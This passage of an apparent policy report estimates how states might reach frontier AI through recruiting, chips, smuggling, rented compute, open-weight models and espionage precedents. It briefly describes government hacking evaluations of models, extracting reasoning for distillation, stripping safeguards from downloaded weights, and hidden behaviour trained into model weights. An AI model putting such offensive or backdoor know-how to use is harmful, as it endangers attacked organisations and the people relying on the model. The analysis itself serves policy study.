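Taking a job with a foreign competitor is usually lawful, even if the employee brings years of experience, but taking documents is not, as Linwei Ding's conviction showed. Telling a new employer exactly which experiments failed may break a confidentiality agreement, but the old employer will rarely find out and may not be able to do much if it does. ASML won $845 million from a former engineer in 2019, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

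Hiring ten researchers at the top reported salary of 20 million yuan each would cost about $28 million a year. That is under 2% of the $1.6 billion that analysts think DeepSeek has spent on servers. But it is nearly three times the most that a leading state hacking group would spend on one operation, according to RAND's scale. Recruits can keep producing new ideas, but they have to move, learn how the new company works and train a model before the state sees results, which could easily take a year.

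Some of the recruit's knowledge also goes out of date. Suppose her old laboratory's methods were a year ahead when she left, and methods improve threefold per year. If she could bring all of them, her new employer would get three times as much work from its chips on her first day. Six months later the employer would have found six months' worth of those improvements by other means, and her secrets would add only a factor of 1.7. After a year they would add nothing. Her judgement about which ideas are worth testing should last much longer, which may be why Chinese companies put people like Wu in charge of research instead of only asking them about Google's training methods.

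The state also can't hire people who don't want to come. Only ten of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed went to China in six years, despite the visa troubles and suspicion that many Chinese scientists faced in America. Other states would find recruiting even harder. Neither Iran nor North Korea has a comparable number of compatriots inside the leading laboratories or could offer a researcher enough chips to do the work.

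## Can a state catch up with its own computing power?

Every route to frontier AI requires chips. A researcher recruited from a leading laboratory needs them to test her ideas, and a state needs them to test a copied method or run stolen weights. A developer that collects answers from a rival's model still has to train a student model on them, and Anthropic argues that Chinese labs need a minimum amount of compute to do this effectively.

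Compute also affects how much the other routes are worth. Suppose two states each spend $40 million on answers from a rival's model, near the low end of the estimated price of Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, and the answers cut the compute each state needs to a quarter. A state with 1,000 chips gains the equivalent of 3,000 more, at about $13,000 each, and a state with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 300,000 more, at about $130 each. Renting a chip for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500, so the smaller state would have done almost as well to rent the extra chips, while the larger state paid less than a hundredth of the rent. Distillation doesn't save compute on all of a developer's work, so both estimates are too high, but the larger state's gain would still be a hundred times the smaller's.

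More computing power makes stolen weights more valuable to a state, because the state can do more with the stolen model, but also less necessary, because it can train a better model of its own. In economists' terms, compute is both a complement to stolen weights and a substitute for them.

### How large the gap is

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 14%, partly because they count different things. The Federal Reserve's October 2025 analysis gave the United States about 74% and China 14%, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes its Chinese figures as lower bounds, because they cover only verified systems and China's infrastructure is hard to see from outside. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of leading AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing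 the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. In October 2026 Epoch used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which a count by location misses.

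The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the gap in training compute between the United States and China at about 16-fold, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. The institute's study also finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) adds that the institute would expect a 16-fold gap to produce a lead of about 13 months, and thinks distillation closes roughly half of that.

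A rough calculation supports the 13-month figure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. If methods also improve threefold per year, a developer's effective compute grows about tenfold per year. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's chips, the same methods and the same growth rate would reach the leader's present level in ln 16 / ln 9.9 = 1.2 years, or a little over 14 months.

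Individual companies are just as far apart. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch concludes that greater efficiency probably can't make up a tenfold difference. An efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, because if both halve the compute they need, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

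Epoch sees one advantage in having less compute. Developers with small training runs can more easily try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, because a failure wastes less of it. But OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, and Epoch doesn't expect developers with less compute to find new methods faster. It thinks only distillation clearly favours followers. Epoch admits that this judgement rests on limited evidence, but it matches the Institute for Progress's finding that distillation closes about half the gap.

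### Chips from China's own factories

China gets AI chips from its own factories, through licensed imports, by smuggling and by renting them abroad. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress estimates the 2026 total at 4.6 million *H100-equivalents* and expects 8.8 million in 2027. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. About 65% of the 2027 total would come from American-designed chips.

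Huawei designs most of China's own AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading chip factory, makes a growing share of them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch's estimates. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of an H100.

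Manufacturing is one limit. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Epoch expects the twofold difference to last through 2030. Huawei can compensate by making chips larger, but larger chips are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips shrinks exponentially with chip area.

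Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% come out working. At the same defect rate, only 0.7^(800/137), or 12%, of the largest practical chips, at about 800 square millimetres, would work. That probably explains why Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon in its main AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400. At that defect rate, the change would raise the share of good pieces from 18% to 35%. SMIC's actual defect rate could be higher or lower.

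Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to produce HBM in volume, so Huawei builds its chips around the memory it can get.

| Huawei chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese factories can make |
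| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Because its memory is slower, the 950PR is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, but not to writing the answer, which requires repeatedly fetching the model's weights from memory.

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch expects that supply to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

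The causes of the gap change between 2026 and 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and it combines each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power, for a total gap of nearly 200-fold. By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte to rise to about ninefold as its chips improve, which still leaves a total gap of about 100-fold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

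Huawei's hardware is better at running finished models than these figures suggest. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, Huawei's chip does less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar but moves just as much data to and from memory per dollar, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can write answers. Huawei also links many more chips into one system than Nvidia does, with 384 at present and 8,192 in a design due in late 2026, although data may travel slowly between distant chips. Relying on domestic chips would therefore be less of a handicap for a state that mainly wants to use AI than for one that wants to train the best model.

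Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to buggy, poorly documented software. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but will accept the extra cost of domestic ones when they have to. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, training on domestic chips has improved a lot since DeepSeek's failure.

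### Licensed imports

American rules on what Nvidia may sell to China have changed repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before Washington required an export licence in April 2025. Washington relaxed the rule in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2026 the Trump administration stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the stronger H200 and began deciding case by case, Just Security reports. Exporters have to show that American customers won't face shortages. Chinese buyers have to follow procedures that support the export controls, and the chips must be available for independent testing in the United States, according to ServerNews.

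Importing H200s could quickly increase China's computing power. The H200 has the same peak computing power as the H100, with more and faster memory, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. That many in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But an export licence doesn't guarantee delivery, and China has already turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

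### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, which gave about 700,000. The two figures are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling remains hidden. The total would be far larger if authorities and reporters find 10% of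 smuggling than if they find 80%.

Customs data also point to large-scale chip smuggling, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggled chips aren't especially expensive for a state. In the largest case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch counts that as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 each. Chips can resell in China for one and a half to two times the original price, or $27,000 to $35,000 each. Selling banned chips isn't illegal in China, so the buyer risks little. It is harder to gather enough of them in one place. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at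 a time, enough for a hacking unit but not for a frontier training run. The big diversion schemes matter more for frontier AI. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

### Chips rented abroad

Renting avoids that problem because the chips are already in large data centres. Until November 2026 it was also mostly legal, since American export law covered chip sales but not remote access. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Just Security reports that some Chinese laboratories have physically carried their training data to clusters there.

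Rented chips make up roughly a fifth of China's compute, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. This rented compute, equal to about 1.2 million H100s, is about a third of what China can use to train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones. The Institute for Progress similarly estimated that China rents one million H100-equivalents, and expected the number to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

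That forecast now depends on US policy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to get one. The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

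According to ChinaTalk, the rule could add six months to the American lead. A simple calculation gives a similar figure for chips. If China lost a third of its best compute, it would have to multiply what remained by 1.5 to recover. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and at that rate the recovery would take ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 = 0.44 years, or a little over five months. The delay to China's models would probably be shorter. If better methods also multiply what each chip can do, so that effective compute grows tenfold per year, the same loss would set the models back only about two months.

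ChinaTalk also considers it uncertain whether the administration, which has wavered on chip sales, will enforce the rule. Two weeks later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology policy as divided between making deals with China and firmly enforcing the controls, and called a middle path the most likely outcome.

### What catching up would cost

Epoch AI uses three months as a rough length for a training run. Using 100,000 H100s for that long would cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the run would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or seven to eight times Epoch's speculative figure for o1. If the developer also used three times as much compute for experiments as for this final run, the total would be about $1.7 billion, excluding the cost of serving customers.

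The chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images and company disclosures. Workers started clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building opened in June 2025. By August 2026 the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, used 170 megawatts and had cost about $6.4 billion. A run like the one above would use the whole site for almost four months. Epoch expects the site to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

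Horinger has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's chips, at the same cost per unit of compute, would take about $91 billion and 2.4 gigawatts. China has plenty of cheap energy, so electricity might be easier to find than chips.

Heffernan reports a Goldman Sachs projection that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $764 billion for the five largest American cloud companies. These figures are second-hand, but the American total is plausible because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts AI investment at nearly $1 trillion a year. A Chinese equivalent of Colossus 2 would therefore use most of a year's spending by all four companies. Spending is growing at similar rates in the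 two countries, so the sevenfold gap isn't closing quickly. Chinese developers also have less income to spend, as the six leading ones earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

A state with $91 billion could in theory pay for 91 espionage operations at the top of RAND's scale. That would be the wrong way to spend the money if the state wanted to keep building models, but the comparison shows why a government might look for something cheaper than matching the leader's data centres.

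### Do export controls only delay China?

Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA argues that restricting chip sales gains American companies only a handful of years. She thinks China has the resources and talent to build its own advanced chip industry, and that cutting it off will convince it to develop frontier AI without American input. Huawei may already be benefiting from the restrictions, because Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have a reason to find the faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks their feedback could improve Huawei's chips faster than the chips' specifications suggest.

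Huawei also plans to fit more transistors on its chips without better lithography machines by stacking one layer on top of another, but its AI chips won't use this method until 2030. In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then China might have working EUV machines, like the prototype in Shenzhen, while American developers might be short of electricity.

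Until then, the evidence that the gap is widening is stronger. Epoch thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 and expects its chips to stay three to four years behind. Even if China expanded its memory production 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028. The Institute for Progress's forecast also implies a widening gap, even though it includes rented and smuggled chips. Growth from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents is a 1.9-fold increase in a year, while the world's total has been growing 3.3-fold. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

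Anthropic expects the advantage to compound as frontier models do more to build their successors, and thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This forecast depends on how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can predict well. So far the lead in models has stayed at about six or seven months despite the gap in chips, though Epoch AI thinks this may be because the overall compute gap hasn't changed much either.

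Whether a delay of several years matters depends on what the state wants. Epoch's optimistic case for Huawei in 2030 is about as much computing power as Stanford's 2026 report counted worldwide, 17.1 million H100-equivalents. With that many chips, China could train models far beyond today's and run them across its government and economy, even if American companies were further ahead than they are now. A government that mainly wants to use AI could accept that gap, but one seeking a decisive lead would have more reason to steal model weights.

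### States without chips or capital

Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the AI compute that Epoch has traced since 2022. Europe will probably have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, mostly from announced projects, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. France would have the largest share. Even a wealthy European country would depend on foreign chips for this capacity, since TSMC makes most of the chips in the world's leading data centres.

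Poorer states can't build a frontier model. The $430 million training run would cost at least half of what North Korea is thought to spend on cyber operations in a year, and North Korea can't legally buy the chips. Renting computing power has become harder too. The November rule applies only to Chinese companies, but it treats any data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator, so anonymous renters of any nationality will find fewer willing providers.

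A small state could still afford the chips to run a model that someone else has trained. It would then need only the model.

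## How far behind the frontier are models anyone can download?

A state can get a trained model without stealing it, because several companies publish their model weights. Downloading these weights gives a state the same control over the model as stealing them would, including the ability to run it privately and remove its safeguards. The state usually also gets a technical report and free software that already runs the model, which a thief may lack. The download costs almost nothing and provokes no rival. But open models reach each level of ability later than the best closed ones.

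### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compares models using its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since then. To account for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculates them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

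The 5% rule favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If catching up means having the higher score, K2.6 was five months behind when it came out and more than six by the end of May. Epoch says this stricter rule would raise the average lag from four months to six. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

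A general index may not reflect the skill a state cares about. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, covers hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from some a data analyst might manage to others that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

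AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. It warns against applying this result to other capabilities, or using it to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

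CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It found the same four-month lag on hacking, but judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate, using a different composite index to put GLM-5.2 level with a model 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, one on hacking and one on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

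| Source and test | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |
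| yaroslavvb, a composite index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap in hacking has widened since the summer. About six months is a reasonable estimate of the overall gap for 2026.

### Why the practical lag may be longer

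Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Epoch can also score only models with enough public results, and leading American companies hold back some of their best models. A government with access to an unreleased model could be further ahead of open models than the index suggests.

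Open models can also be much less capable than closed ones even when the lag is short. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI in July. One part used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open model. But it never achieved the most serious result, making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses, which the best closed models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. On a 32-step simulated network, K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

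A slightly less reliable model can be much less useful for long tasks. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at 98.7% of them would complete about 66% of its attacks, while one that succeeded at 93% would complete only about 10%. This calculation is only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and models often stall at a particular one. The test may overstate the difference that ordinary customers would see, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards.

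A state can partly make up for lower reliability by trying more often. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance of success each give a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. Extra attempts can be cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' list prices, a full-length run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. But AISI's networks have no active defenders, and in a real attack the first failure might alert the defenders.

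A model can also score well on benchmarks before it is useful. R1 rivalled o1 on some tests, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open models have become much more useful since early 2025, although the measured lag has not shrunk.

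### Who publishes the best open models

American companies published the first important open models. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, recounts that OpenAI released the weights of its first language model but kept GPT-3 and most later models closed. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights leaked publicly a week later. That July, Meta let anyone download Llama 2. Someone who had stolen the first Llama could have downloaded its successor for free less than five months later.

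The strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. OpenAI returned to open releases in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, but an Alibaba model published the month before scored 145.8. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, lists newer American open models from Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI. It also reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Epoch AI cautions that OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market, because most people who use Claude probably don't go through it.

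ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains Chinese companies' open releases as a strategy for companies that trail the leaders, which give up revenue to gain trust, worldwide users and a recognised brand. A foreign company that would never send customer data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

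The Chinese government gains little from downloading Chinese open models, because their developers are already under its jurisdiction. American open models are weaker, so they wouldn't take China to the frontier either. Downloading open models matters most to states without a leading developer.

### What a dependent state can do with them

In June 2026 these states learned how quickly they could lose access to American models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't identify those users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone else might switch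 off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that only a few states can train frontier models at the leaders' pace, but that controlling where and how a model runs is much more achievable. They recommend that a state that depends on foreign models negotiate guaranteed access to them, run AI on its own infrastructure and keep open-weight models as a hedge. They also recommend that it pool resources with its neighbours, develop its own experts and maintain basic cyber security. Under this plan, a government might use an American model for most work and keep an open one ready on its own servers, so that a ban would leave it with a somewhat weaker model instead of none.

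Such a reserve is affordable. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which would fit on five servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Renting these servers at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $700,000 a year. Serving a whole ministry would take more chips, but the state could wait to rent them until it needed them, if a contract guaranteed the supply.

ORF Middle East, a think tank, makes a stronger case for open models. Only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models with the best hacking skills, it says, and nobody choosing them can know who will be attacked next. Open models may therefore be the only realistic way for most states to build AI into their cyber defences in the near term.

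Woodward and Rogoyski agree that open models are more capable than people commonly assume, but consider them "more politically exposed". A state can keep the models it has downloaded but depends on the producer for the next one. The weights could also be a risk. If a developer can train a secret passphrase into a model to recognise stolen copies, it could train in other hidden behaviour too, and a government would struggle to find it by examining trillions of numbers.

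### Will the supply last?

Developers often change their minds about publishing their models. Epoch AI notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open-source AI "the path forward" in July 2024, but that the company later backed away from it. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, though it has since published Muse Glimmer. Alibaba has kept some of its recent Qwen models closed. Baidu moved from closed to open models, citing DeepSeek's success. So far, when one developer has stopped publishing, others have continued, but a state that relies on free models depends on companies choosing to keep publishing them.

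China's government may soon have more say over those plans. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of controlled exports. ChinaTalk says companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's top ten. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, but Kimi K3 and three others have passed the second. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule that would apply only to models trained on data China considers sensitive.

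Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the draft rules as a proposal on 3 December. They wouldn't stop open releases outright. Weights that are already public would be exempt, and The Straits Times reports that the government promises streamlined procedures, such as automatic licensing, for exports involving open-source AI. But the thresholds would soon cover most leading Chinese models, since Alibaba plans models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion weights. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply. A state that turned to Chinese models because Washington could cut off American ones would face a similar risk from Beijing.

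The American proposals of 2026 mostly concern the use of Chinese models in the United States. According to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered security warnings and limits on government purchases. They had also looked at putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October they had not listed any company over the distillation allegations. Hindustan Times reports a milder plan to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

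None of these measures would stop Brazil or Kenya from downloading Kimi K3. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. American pressure could still reduce the supply of future models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Washington could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. Sanctioned companies could lose customers and access to rented chips, leaving them less able to train models and give them away.

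Open models may also stay close to the frontier partly because their developers train them on closed models' answers (distillation). The Institute for Progress thinks distillation closes about half of what would otherwise be a 13-month gap between American and Chinese models. That estimate includes closed Chinese models, but most of the leading open developers are Chinese, so it is a rough guide to the effect on open models. If American companies completely prevented distillation, open models' lag might approach a year.

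Frontier companies are trying to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. Zhou reports that Anthropic no longer lets users edit a conversation's history, which was one way to extract a model's reasoning. Companies could also reserve their best models for selected customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But Chinese developers have found important methods of their own, and they would keep the answers they have already collected. If the restrictions worked, the lag would probably grow over a year or two, so a state that relied on open models would have time to notice.

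### What a constant lag means

If frontier models improve faster, the gap in ability can grow even while the lag in months stays the same. The gap Epoch measured grew only slightly, from about 7 points to 8, but AISI's warning about the April models applies here. If closed models make another such jump, open models could be much less useful than closed ones for the hardest tasks while still only six months behind.

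A constant lag is a serious problem for an intelligence service that wants to break into a well-defended network. By the time an open model can find a certain kind of flaw, defenders with closed models have had about six months to find and fix it. The service's rivals can download the same model, so it gives the service no lasting advantage. The same is true for a government that hopes to win a race to automate AI research.

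Many targets are less well defended, though. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. A model six or seven months behind the frontier was good enough, probably because the fixes showed where the flaws were. A state could therefore do a lot with a free model against organisations that are slow to install updates.

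For ordinary government work, the lag matters even less. A ministry that could have used GPT-5.2 to draft documents and write software in December 2025 could probably have done the same work with GLM-5.2 by June 2026, with no risk of losing the model later. It would also have to wait about six months for each later improvement.

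## What have states chosen in the past, and what are they choosing now?

Long before AI, states had to choose between stealing a technology and building it themselves. Three Cold War cases are documented well enough to judge what the theft achieved.

### The Soviet bomb

Soviet intelligence first heard of Anglo-American talk of an atomic bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, began. According to a US Department of Energy history (OSTI), hundreds of Americans passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and Soviet sources in Britain were even better. One of the most valuable was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British bomb team who worked at Los Alamos in 1944. He told the Soviets about implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze nuclear material until it can sustain a chain reaction. He also gave them a sketch of the American bomb with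 its important dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995).

The historian David Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut months or even years off the Soviet programme. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate that Fuchs's spying cut six months to two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put the figure at one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). Dean knew what Fuchs had known but could see little of the Soviet programme, so his estimate deserves the least weight.

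The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered an all-out effort. If spying saved six months to two years, the project would otherwise have taken four and a half to six years, so spying shortened it by 11% to 33%. In 1946 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb might come between 1950 and 1953, which is consistent with a project of that length.

The spies couldn't supply plutonium. The Soviet Union had to mine uranium and build an industrial complex in the Urals, where its first production reactor started up in June 1948. A reactor makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running continuously at its initial 100 megawatts, the Soviet reactor needed about two months to make the 6 kilograms in a bomb of the American type. Workers then had to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel.

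In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had produced the Soviet bomb. The scientists were furious and published the secret record of their own work. They admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid dead ends, but said it left them many problems to solve. Both groups had reputations to protect, though the scientists' later work supports their account. The 1949 bomb closely followed the American design because the Americans had shown that it worked, and in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own. The theft saved time and reduced the risk of a failed first test, but the state still paid for nearly everything it would have needed without spies.

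### Copying IBM's computers

In the 1960s Soviet institutes built many kinds of computer, and a program written for one often wouldn't run on another. IBM had solved this problem with the System/360, a family of small and large machines announced in 1964 that all ran the same programs. At the end of 1967 the Soviet government decided to base a common series of computers on IBM's design. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet machine of the time, the BESM-6, opposed the idea.

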